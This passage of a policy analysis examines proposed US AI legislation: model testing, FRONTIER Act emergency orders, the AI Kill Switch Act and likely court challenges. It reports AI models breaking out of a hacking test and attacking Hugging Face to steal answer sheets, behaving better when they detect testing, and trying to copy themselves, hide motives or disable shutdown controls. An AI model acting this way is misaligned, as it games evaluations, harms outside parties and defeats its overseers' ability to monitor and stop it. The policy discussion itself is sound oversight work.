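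The best way to protect model weights during testing is to test models on the companies' own computers, as the SAFE AI Act would. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy do the same, because he could choose not to ask for the weights. But it contains no rules for protecting whatever he did collect. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, but that doesn't prevent hackers from stealing them.

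### Dangers that tests miss

Testers have a few weeks with a model before millions of people use it in ways the testers never thought of. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, so an agency could run a test on time and learn little from it.

Daniel Ho of Stanford University warns that testing before release is "important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update. He wants lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after release, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks. Cantwell's framework includes incident reports and continuous testing.

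Supporters of testing accept that it is not enough on its own. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for both mandatory, independent evaluations and binding government standards. They argued that recent incidents, in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, showed that models need more examination before companies deploy them, internally or to the public.

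Testing, even if imperfect, is most valuable for open models, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. The main risk is false confidence, because a company could advertise a model as government-tested even if the testers had found serious problems or had looked for the wrong problems. Publishing a summary of the results, as OpenAI's framework would require, would make it harder to mislead people this way.

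### Political misuse

An administration could also use testing to hold back a company it disliked. In August, Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained that the Trump administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow similar behaviour. The Secretary could demand one company's training data and ask its rival for much less. Because much of the testing would be classified, outsiders might never find out.

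Supporters of a statute can point out that officials already have this kind of discretion and that Congress could narrow it. Anthropic's proposal would hold models of equal ability to the same standards. One of its optional safeguards would let the agency act only on specific findings, such as an evaluator's conclusion that a model was dangerous, rather than on its own view of the risk.

OpenAI's design would not let officials keep a model off the market. This makes it weak on safety, but it also gives the best protection against political misuse, because a hostile official could publish a harsh report but could not block the release. Cantwell's design would protect the public better, but companies would depend on auditors being independent of both the industry and the White House.

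## Orders to correct, restrict or stop a model

Tests and inspections can show that a model is dangerous, but they protect the public only if someone can act on the result. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government needs such a power if it relies on private inspectors, because it "must always retain the authority to act when the private layer fails".

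The power would cover every frontier developer, including small companies that wouldn't need a safety plan or an inspector. It would take effect on the day the act became law, because it doesn't depend on the rules that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

### What the Secretary would have to find

The Secretary could issue an order if he found that a company's work on a model, or its use of one, presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The July text before the House would require him to state the facts and his main reasons in writing. He would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule her.

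If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, he would also have to apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding. The bill does not require him to publish any, so he could avoid this step by publishing none. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both the federal and California proposals for leaving it unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for the Secretary to publish his methods.

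An order could be limited to one group of users, one purpose or one means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard was missing. If a model was good at attacking power stations, for example, the Secretary could stop the public from using it to write and run code but leave the rest of the chatbot available. The order would have to include a timeline for compliance, the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger.

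The bill does not require the Secretary to consider the harm a shutdown could do. A hospital whose software ran on a suspended model might have no immediate replacement. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that depend on a model. A careful Secretary could issue a partial order or set a later date for hospitals. Congress could also require the Secretary to explain in writing why a narrower order would not be enough.

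A company that broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That may not be enough to deter the largest developers. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum penalty for a single violation would be about 7% of revenue. The criminal penalties would worry the people in charge more. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could also get a court to enforce the order without the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

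### From the first order to the first judge

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, he would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If he decided there was no time, he could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order, the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary takes all the time the bill allows. He then issues a final order on day 44, and the company sues the same day.

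| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Company receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Company's last day to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing and the decision |
| 44 | Secretary issues a final order; company sues |
| 45 | Provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 54 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
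| 134 | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could not issue a final order until he had decided the company's request. If he missed his deadline, the provisional order would lapse on day 45, and he could not issue another on the same facts. A company could shorten this schedule by asking for a hearing on the day it received the order. The decision would then be due by day 30, and the provisional order would lapse no later than day 37.

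At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the company all the information he had relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But he would choose the hearing officer, and the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence".

Before a final order, courts could hear only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's position or authority under the act, was unconstitutional. Once the order was final, the company could ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to decide whether it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge decided otherwise.

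A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no maximum number of renewals, so an order could in theory last for years. The company could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. He would have to lift the order if the danger had passed.

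Congress would learn about an order sooner than the public would. The committees would get the provisional order and the reasons for it within three days, and could hold their own hearing. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but not provisional orders. Section 8 does not stop the company from announcing the order.

### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could not rely on another statute unless that statute expressly referred to section 8. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

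The clause is meant to prevent the kind of improvised action that Anthropic faced in June. If the administration believed that a model could cause a disaster within days, it would have to use a procedure with written reasons, time limits and a hearing, rather than an export letter or an order under the Defense Production Act.

The President would still have a great deal of influence, because he can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce. The clause would stop him from signing the order himself or giving the job to the Pentagon, but not from telling the Secretary what he wanted.

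The clause also leaves agencies free to act on other grounds. Commerce could restrict foreigners' access to a model to keep the technology from a rival country, and the FTC could act against a developer that had deceived its customers. Officials could try to avoid section 8 by citing one of these grounds, but the clause covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a judge could look at their real reasons. In June, for example, Anthropic could have pointed to David Sacks's public statement that a tester had obtained a working cyberweapon as evidence of those reasons. That argument might still have failed, because a cyberweapon cannot necessarily kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

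The clause would also not apply if officials thought a danger was serious but not imminent, so they could use any older statute that fitted. A developer could therefore have better protection when officials thought its model was about to cause a catastrophe than when they thought the danger was less urgent. Congress could correct this by extending the clause to every restriction based on catastrophic risk, but it would then need to give the Secretary some power to act before a risk became imminent.

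The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, which might include informal pressure such as a request to delay a release. But a company that agreed to the request would probably not challenge it in court.

### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did so to get the answer sheets for the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol and that the targets were Hugging Face's data pipelines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled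 as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

It is doubtful whether the Secretary of Commerce could have used section 8, because stealing test answers does far less than $1 billion of damage. He could have argued that models that hack a stranger for a better score might next attack something more important. OpenAI could have replied that it had repaired its test environment. The Secretary would have had a better chance of defending a narrow order, such as a ban on running hacking tests on computers with any connection to the internet.

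In response, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also sought a markup in September, a committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. The bill was still in committee in early December.

The nine topics that a safety plan must cover include protecting model weights from theft but not keeping a model inside its test environment, a gap his proposal would fill. A containment rule could require developers to disconnect test computers from the internet, or to have a person watch any test that needs a connection. Such a rule would probably have done more to prevent the July attack than an emergency order, because nobody in government knew about the models' behaviour in time to stop it. But strict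 isolation makes some tests less realistic, since a model usually needs a network to hack.

### The Homeland Security bill

The Lieu-Moran bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make large AI companies maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to use those means after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence.

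Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his office. In the same article, Moran said AI would keep advancing "and it should".

The power would arise only after one of four kinds of incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
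- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
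|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Companies | All frontier developers | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop |
| First appeal | Request a hearing within 10 days; decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days |
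| Court review | After a final order | Available immediately |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |
| Prison for wilful violations | Up to 10 years | None |

Suppose a test shows that an obedient model can design a dangerous virus for anyone who asks. The Secretary of Commerce could act under section 8 before anyone used it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not use the Kill Switch Act, because the model has neither disobeyed nor hurt anyone. But if a customer service model hid a trivial mistake from its monitoring software, Homeland Security could legally act under the Kill Switch Act, while section 8 would almost certainly not apply. The order would have to be proportionate, so a complete shutdown would be hard to justify.

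The Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested at the time. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the models left the controlled environment and attacked a real company. That seems the better reading, but the sponsors could settle the question by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects an outsider's computers.

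The bill's best feature is its requirement that companies be able to cut off users, suspend individual accounts and stop a system altogether. Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an older version. The FRONTIER Act contains no such requirement, so the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop a model when the company had no quick way to do so.

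The department could also issue subpoenas and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed, but Section 8 would not let Commerce demand evidence before issuing an order. The Secretary could ask for an inspector's report on one of the largest developers, but for a smaller company he would depend mainly on incident reports.

The Kill Switch Act has weaker limits on how long an order lasts, with no end date and no conditions for lifting it. A company would have to win an appeal or persuade the department to lift the order. If the department did not answer a petition within five days, the petition would automatically be denied.

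If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. The Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8, so a developer could argue that the exclusivity clause blocked any Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophe. An added sentence in either bill could prevent this dispute. The sponsors would also have to decide which Secretary acted first, because a company could otherwise receive two different orders about the same model.

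### Whether "imminent" is too late

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but they would let the Secretary act while the disaster was still months away.

A judge might still give the word "imminent" its ordinary meaning. If a company planned to release a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, the company could argue that no known terrorist was trying to use it. The Secretary would reply that the risk would begin on the day of release. The literal reading supports him, but he would have to act without knowing whether a court would agree.

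Federal mining law has a better definition. An inspector can order miners out if a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before the operator can remove it. For AI, this test would let the Secretary act early against an open model, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded.

In a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", along with due process for companies. A danger can be serious without threatening 50 people, so this authority could cover smaller disasters than section 8 does. But "immediate" sounds stricter than "present or impending", and a court could make the government wait longer before acting. The sponsors could avoid both problems by defining the phrase.

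Officials also tend to use emergency powers late, however the law is worded. In August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended a weedkiller called DCPA, which could harm unborn babies. This was the agency's first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years, and it came two years after the manufacturer had submitted a study of the danger. Stopping a product is drastic, so officials usually want more evidence first. A Secretary of Commerce would feel the same pressure to wait before stopping an AI model with hundreds of millions of users.

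### Corrections without an emergency

Rep. Trahan's November revision would add a less drastic power to order a developer to make specific corrections when there is no emergency. Under the July text, the Secretary could attach safeguards to an emergency order but could not order corrections before a danger became imminent.

Suppose a company rejects an inspector's advice to have two people approve every copy of its model weights. Section 8 would probably not apply unless a theft was about to happen. A power to order corrections would let the government require the second approval and leave the model on the market.

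Mine inspectors work in a similar way. For an ordinary breach of the safety rules, the inspector sets a deadline for the repair. If the operator misses it without good reason, the inspector can close the affected part of the mine, though most problems don't lead to a closure.

Officials would probably order corrections much more often than they would stop models, and that is the best argument for limiting the power to order corrections. An official could order dozens of small changes that together take a company months of work, and each would attract less attention than a shutdown. The official might also be wrong about the engineering. For example, a correction that made a model refuse more questions about chemistry could hinder researchers without stopping a determined attacker. Congress could require the government to identify the danger behind each correction and let the company propose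 an equally effective alternative.

### Copies and openly released weights

Section 8 is meant to stop a company from avoiding an order by changing its model slightly. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover any version made by modifying the weights, including by further training, compression or merging with another model. It would cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Developers often train a new model on an older one's answers, which can pass on the same dangerous abilities.

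An order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. It would not bind an unrelated person who had downloaded the model's weights before it was issued and ran them on a private computer.

A website that hosts open models, such as Hugging Face, would be a borderline case. If the developer defied an order by keeping its model on the site, the site could be acting together with the developer once it knew of the order. But if the site refused the developer's request to remove the model, it would be acting alone, and the Secretary might have no power over it. Congress could let him order hosting sites to remove a model, which would slow its spread but not delete existing copies.

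He might be able to act against a company that retrained an open model. The bill counts the computing used for both the original training and any later training, so the company that retrained the model could itself be a frontier developer. An order against a Chinese developer would be lawful if the company did business in the United States, but hard to enforce if it had little property there.

The order would therefore have to come before the weights were public. Section 8 allows this, but nobody would have to tell the Secretary that a release was coming. The bill requires a public report when a company releases a model, not before, and only the largest developers would have inspectors who could warn him. Requiring companies to give Commerce 30 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights would solve most of this problem. The burden would be small, since companies normally plan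 a release for longer than that.

Semafor points out that a clever model might also resist by copying itself to other computers, hiding its motives or disabling the shutdown switch, and that developers have already caught models trying all three. A legal order binds people, so it would not stop a copy running on a server the company did not know about. Companies could reduce this danger by regularly testing the shutdown controls and keeping them on separate systems that the model cannot change.

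### Abuse and the wait for a judge

Section 8 would give a company much better protection than Anthropic had in June. The company would get written reasons and a hearing, and Congress would get a copy of the order within days.

But the company could still lose a lot before a judge looked at the evidence. If a model earned $10 billion a year, 45 days off the market would cost about $1.2 billion in revenue, and customers who switched to a rival might not come back. Commerce began to relax the June restriction after 18 days, when it allowed release to some trusted partners. An order under section 8 could be issued and lifted in that time without any court reviewing whether the facts supported it.

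A Secretary could avoid court review of the basis for a provisional order by letting the order lapse, because the bill allows that review only after a final order replaces it. Without one, the company could challenge only the law itself or the Secretary's authority under it. The ban on repeated provisional orders covers the same or substantially similar activity, and a company's next model might count as different, so a hostile Secretary could delay several releases by up to 45 days each. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress, but a company that thought it was being punished for its political views would probably have no quick way into court, because the bill doesn't allow early claims about how the Secretary used the power.

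There are good reasons to delay court review of these orders. If a model were helping someone attack the electricity grid, a court that suspended the order for a week could allow the attack to succeed. Judges also have little experience assessing AI models, and some of the evidence would be classified.

Those reasons justify an order that takes effect immediately, but not a wait of more than six weeks. When a federal judge blocks someone's actions without hearing that person first, the order normally lasts only 14 days, and the judge needs a good reason to extend it. Mining law offers another approach by letting a mine operator challenge an inspector's order before a commission independent of the Labor Department.

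Congress could let a developer go to the Washington court as soon as it received a provisional order. The order would stay in force while the judge took perhaps ten days to decide whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for it. This would also partly meet Sen. Cruz's demand for a role for independent judges. The Secretary would have to prepare his evidence faster, but he should already have most of it before he shuts down a product that millions of people use.

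Early review would not help if the Secretary refused to act. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. He could protect a favoured company by doing nothing, and the bill would not require him to explain why. Congress could require him to send the committees a written answer to every referral, so that there would at least be a record of any refusal.

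## Whether the courts would uphold the grant

A developer that received an emergency order or a large fine could challenge the statute behind it as well as the decision itself. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has changed much of the law on what Congress may leave to agencies, and most of its rulings make a detailed new AI statute safer than a new use of an old one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably survive, except perhaps for the delay before a judge can examine the basis for a provisional order and the threat of prison for breaking the order in the meantime.

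### An intelligible principle

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from transferring that power to others. Congress can leave decisions to an agency only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The phrase comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*, a 1928 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust customs duties.

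The U.S. Supreme Court's latest major ruling on how much power Congress can delegate to agencies is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Under that ruling, Congress must make clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its authority ends, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law. An agency whose decisions affect the entire economy needs more guidance than one that settles a narrow technical question.

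The Supreme Court has struck down only two grants of power for lacking an adequate standard, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for industries throughout the country. The Court has accepted standards as loose as "just and reasonable" rates and the "public interest".

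A challenger would attack the FRONTIER Act's requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because two officials could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. In his dissent in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that power over a whole industry calls for "far more detailed instructions" than a small task such as designing a tax stamp. *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, notes that under all three main opinions, the guidance Congress must give increases with the size of the power it grants.

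The government would reply that courts read a standard together with the rest of the statute. The act sets casualty and dollar thresholds for a catastrophe, limits it to a few kinds of incident, and covers only a handful of companies. Congress has therefore set a policy and boundaries, even if the test is hard to apply. In 2001 the Court upheld a law that told an agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", a standard that leaves at least as much to the agency's judgement.

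The courts would very likely uphold the benefit-risk test. Several years ago a majority of the justices seemed interested in a stricter doctrine, but in 2025 only Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined Gorsuch in supporting one. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an article on the Cato Institute's website, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a future delegation. That is true, but the Court has not struck one down for about 90 years. Congress could further reduce the risk of losing in court by stating whose benefits count.

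The courts would probably uphold the act's registration fees too. The Under Secretary would have to charge large developers fees "sufficient to offset" the cost of running the register. In the 2025 case the challengers argued that "sufficient" sets a minimum but no maximum. The Court held that it sets both, just as asking a friend to order sufficient food for five people also limits how much the friend should order.

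### Private inspectors

The agency in that case also relied on a private company to estimate how much money the fund needed. A federal appeals court had objected to this "double-layered delegation", from Congress to the agency and from the agency to the company. The Supreme Court reversed because the company only gave advice and the agency made the decisions.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed inspectors would have more influence than that company. They would choose their own methods and could inspect more often than the minimum of twice a year. But the Under Secretary would approve their plans and could revoke their licences. The bill also does not expressly require developers to follow the inspectors' recommendations. Omitting that requirement weakens the bill as safety policy but makes it easier to defend in court.

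Sen. Cantwell's framework carries more risk because a private auditor could keep a model off the market by refusing to approve it. A developer could argue that Congress had given a private body the power to ban its product. According to Notice & Comment, the Court has never formally recognised a separate rule against delegating power to private bodies, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubts that one exists. In June 2025 the Court sent cases about a private horse-racing regulator back to the lower courts. Cantwell could avoid most of the problem by letting a developer appeal to the agency, which would make the final decision.

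### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal, relying on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that those words did not clearly authorise the agency to do this.

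The most recent major test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" importation but does not mention tariffs. Six justices ruled against him. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

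Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. He quoted a warning from the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. But the three dissenters mainly wanted an exception for foreign affairs, and one of them, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, has supported the doctrine in domestic matters.

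Suppose the administration used export law to make every American developer get a licence before releasing a model to Americans. The developers could point out that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before June 2026. Roberts treated a similar lack of precedent as evidence in the tariff case, because no president had used the emergency act to impose tariffs in about 50 years. The developers would first have to overcome export law's limits on judicial review, but they would probably win if a court heard the argument.

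The administration can use old statutes with more confidence for a narrow restriction on foreigners than for a general licensing system. The June letter to Anthropic, for example, would be easier to defend because it concerned one company's foreign users and staff, and Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to powers over foreign affairs other than tariffs.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this dispute, because it expressly lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Roberts contrasted the emergency act with laws that mention tariffs by name and limit them, in one case to 15 percent for 150 days. Some also require an investigation first. Section 8 has similar limits, including written findings and expiry dates.

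The doctrine could still stop an official from reading a much bigger power into a new AI statute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary write any rule "reasonably necessary" to run the inspection system. If she used that clause to require government approval before every release, a court would probably strike down the rule.

The same problem would arise under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill if the Department of Energy relied on the duty to "participate" in testing to delay a release indefinitely. A judge would be reluctant to read so large a power into one word. If the sponsors want the department to have a veto, they should write one into the bill, with a standard and a deadline.

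### Who decides what the statute means

From 1984 to 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view but do not have to follow it. That view carries more weight if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it.

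Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, either by expressly telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The Court's examples include a law on reporting defects at nuclear facilities that create a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define by regulation. In such cases a court checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but does not replace the agency's judgement with its own.

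*Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) proposes telling the two situations apart by the type of grant. A specific grant tells an agency to make rules on a particular subject, and Hickman and Wildermuth think courts should review those rules with restraint. A general or "housekeeping" grant lets the agency make whatever rules it needs to run a statute, and in their view courts should then use their own judgement about what the statute means. They would treat grants with features of both like specific grants.

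Applied to the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, their approach gives roughly this result:

| Subject | Grant to the Under Secretary | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents of safety plans | Specific, section 3(b) | Restrained |
| Licensing and minimum requirements for assessments | Specific, section 3(c)(1) to (5) | Restrained |
| Other rules "reasonably necessary" for inspections | General or mixed, section 3(c)(6) | Disputed |
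| Criteria for "substantial" and "material" modifications | Specific, section 3(d) | Restrained, within Congress's definitions |
| Higher thresholds for coverage | Specific, section 3(f) | Restrained, but she could not lower them |
| Meaning of "loss of control" | None | Court decides |
| Meaning of "imminent catastrophic risk" | None | Court decides |

For example, the Under Secretary might rule that further training in chemistry is a substantial modification. The developer could argue that Congress's definition covers only changes in how a model "is deployed", and the Under Secretary could not win just by showing that the phrase was unclear.

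She would have a good answer in the bill's separate definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" suggests that Congress regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as substantial modifications. A court might accept this, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding retraining to the main definition.

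Lawyers still disagree about how much room *Loper Bright* leaves for agencies. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, stress independent review by judges and the original public meaning of statutes. Ellen Aprill, writing for Notice & Comment, found that the sources the Court cited in its passage on delegation give less guidance than she had hoped. Congress would be safest copying wording that the Court has already approved. For example, the bill could require developers to report any "loss of control, as defined by regulations of the Under Secretary".

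### Appointing the Under Secretary

The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for "principal" officers, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" ones. An inferior officer can issue binding rules. An officer's status depends mainly on whether someone whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed directs and supervises the officer's work, as the Supreme Court explained in *Edmond v. United States* in 1997.

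Two later cases show what supervision means. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court found it unconstitutional for patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce to issue decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the Health Secretary's appointment of a panel whose recommendations determine which preventive care insurers must cover for free. The Secretary could dismiss the panel's members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect.

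The Secretary of Commerce could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary, since the bill does not protect her from removal. It is less clear whether he could block her rules. Section 8 gives him the final decision on emergency orders, but section 3 gives the rulemaking power to her and does not mention his approval. A challenger could argue that Congress left him out on purpose.

A court would probably find the Secretary's general authority over the department sufficient and uphold the appointment. If it did not, companies could challenge every rule the appointee had signed. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that lets the Secretary review and reject those rules. Rep. Trahan's November revision would instead require Senate confirmation for the new assistant secretary.

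### An independent AI regulator

Senate confirmation would not protect that official from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a reason. The commission's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld the same protection. Courts at first applied that case broadly to other boards with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

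The Court reasoned that writing binding rules, deciding enforcement cases and suing companies are all executive work, which the president must control. An AI regulator with any of these powers would therefore have to answer to the president. This rules out a traditional independent AI commission, even one with members from both parties and fixed terms.

Critics of the ruling worry about political loyalty. The ABA Journal describes the president's dismissals at the trade commission as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. A president could also dismiss an AI regulator for ordering a correction to a favoured company's model. The majority answered that officials whom the president does not control often become more dependent on Congress, and that voters need to know whom to blame. The accountability argument is reasonable, but it would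 not help a company that the president disliked.

The Court left a few exceptions open. One may be the Federal Reserve, because of its historical role. On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve official whom the administration had not allowed to argue her case, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) on the National Constitution Center's blog. An AI regulator could not easily claim a similar historical role.

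A more useful exception covers bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. Congress could probably create a body that tested AI models and reported to lawmakers, and protect its staff from dismissal by the president, as long as the body could not write rules or issue orders. The staff could then publish unwelcome results without risking their jobs, but only an official whom the president could dismiss would have the power to act on them.

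The ruling also makes it harder to copy mining law, which lets an operator challenge an inspector's order before an independent commission. That commission's members have the same kind of job protection that the Court rejected in *Slaughter*, so they may lose it. A developer that wanted a neutral decision on an emergency order would be safer with a federal judge.

If Congress protected an AI regulator from dismissal anyway, a court would probably strike out the protection and leave the agency's powers in place. Sponsors should therefore consider whether they would still want the agency if the president controlled it. A statute that put the powers inside Commerce would not depend on such protection. It may also be easier to defend against a nondelegation challenge, because Justice Kavanaugh has suggested that broad grants to independent agencies raise greater concerns, according to the Americans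 for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

### Acting first and hearing the company later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking property without "due process of law", which usually means a hearing beforehand. Courts allow exceptions in emergencies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh what the company could lose, the risk of a mistake and the public's need for speed.

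The government's best precedent for section 8 is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). The Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a surface mine immediately, before a hearing, if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. A model that could help someone release a pathogen is at least as urgent a case for acting before a hearing.

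But the mine operators in *Hodel* could get help much sooner. The Secretary of the Interior had to answer their requests for temporary relief within five days, and they could then go to court. A developer under section 8 might wait 40 days for the Secretary's decision, and a judge might never examine the evidence.

The bill would still let a developer challenge the delay in court on the first day by claiming that section 8 itself is unconstitutional. The government would point to the written reasons, the hearing and the expiry dates. A court might well uphold the section in general but object to its use in a weak case, such as an order issued without warning over a danger officials had known about for months.

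The criminal penalties are harder to defend, because someone could go to prison for breaking a provisional order whose factual basis no court could yet review. At trial, the defendant might be unable to argue that the Secretary had no evidence of danger. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that prosecutors could not rely on an earlier deportation order to prove a crime if the defendants had never had a meaningful chance to have a court review it.

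Prosecutors could cite *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which the Court upheld convictions for breaking wartime price controls even though the defendants could not contest the controls at trial. But Congress had given those defendants a separate court where they could have challenged the controls. The FRONTIER Act provides a similar way to challenge final orders but not provisional ones. Either early court review of provisional orders or a clause letting defendants challenge them at trial would fix this.

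### Fines

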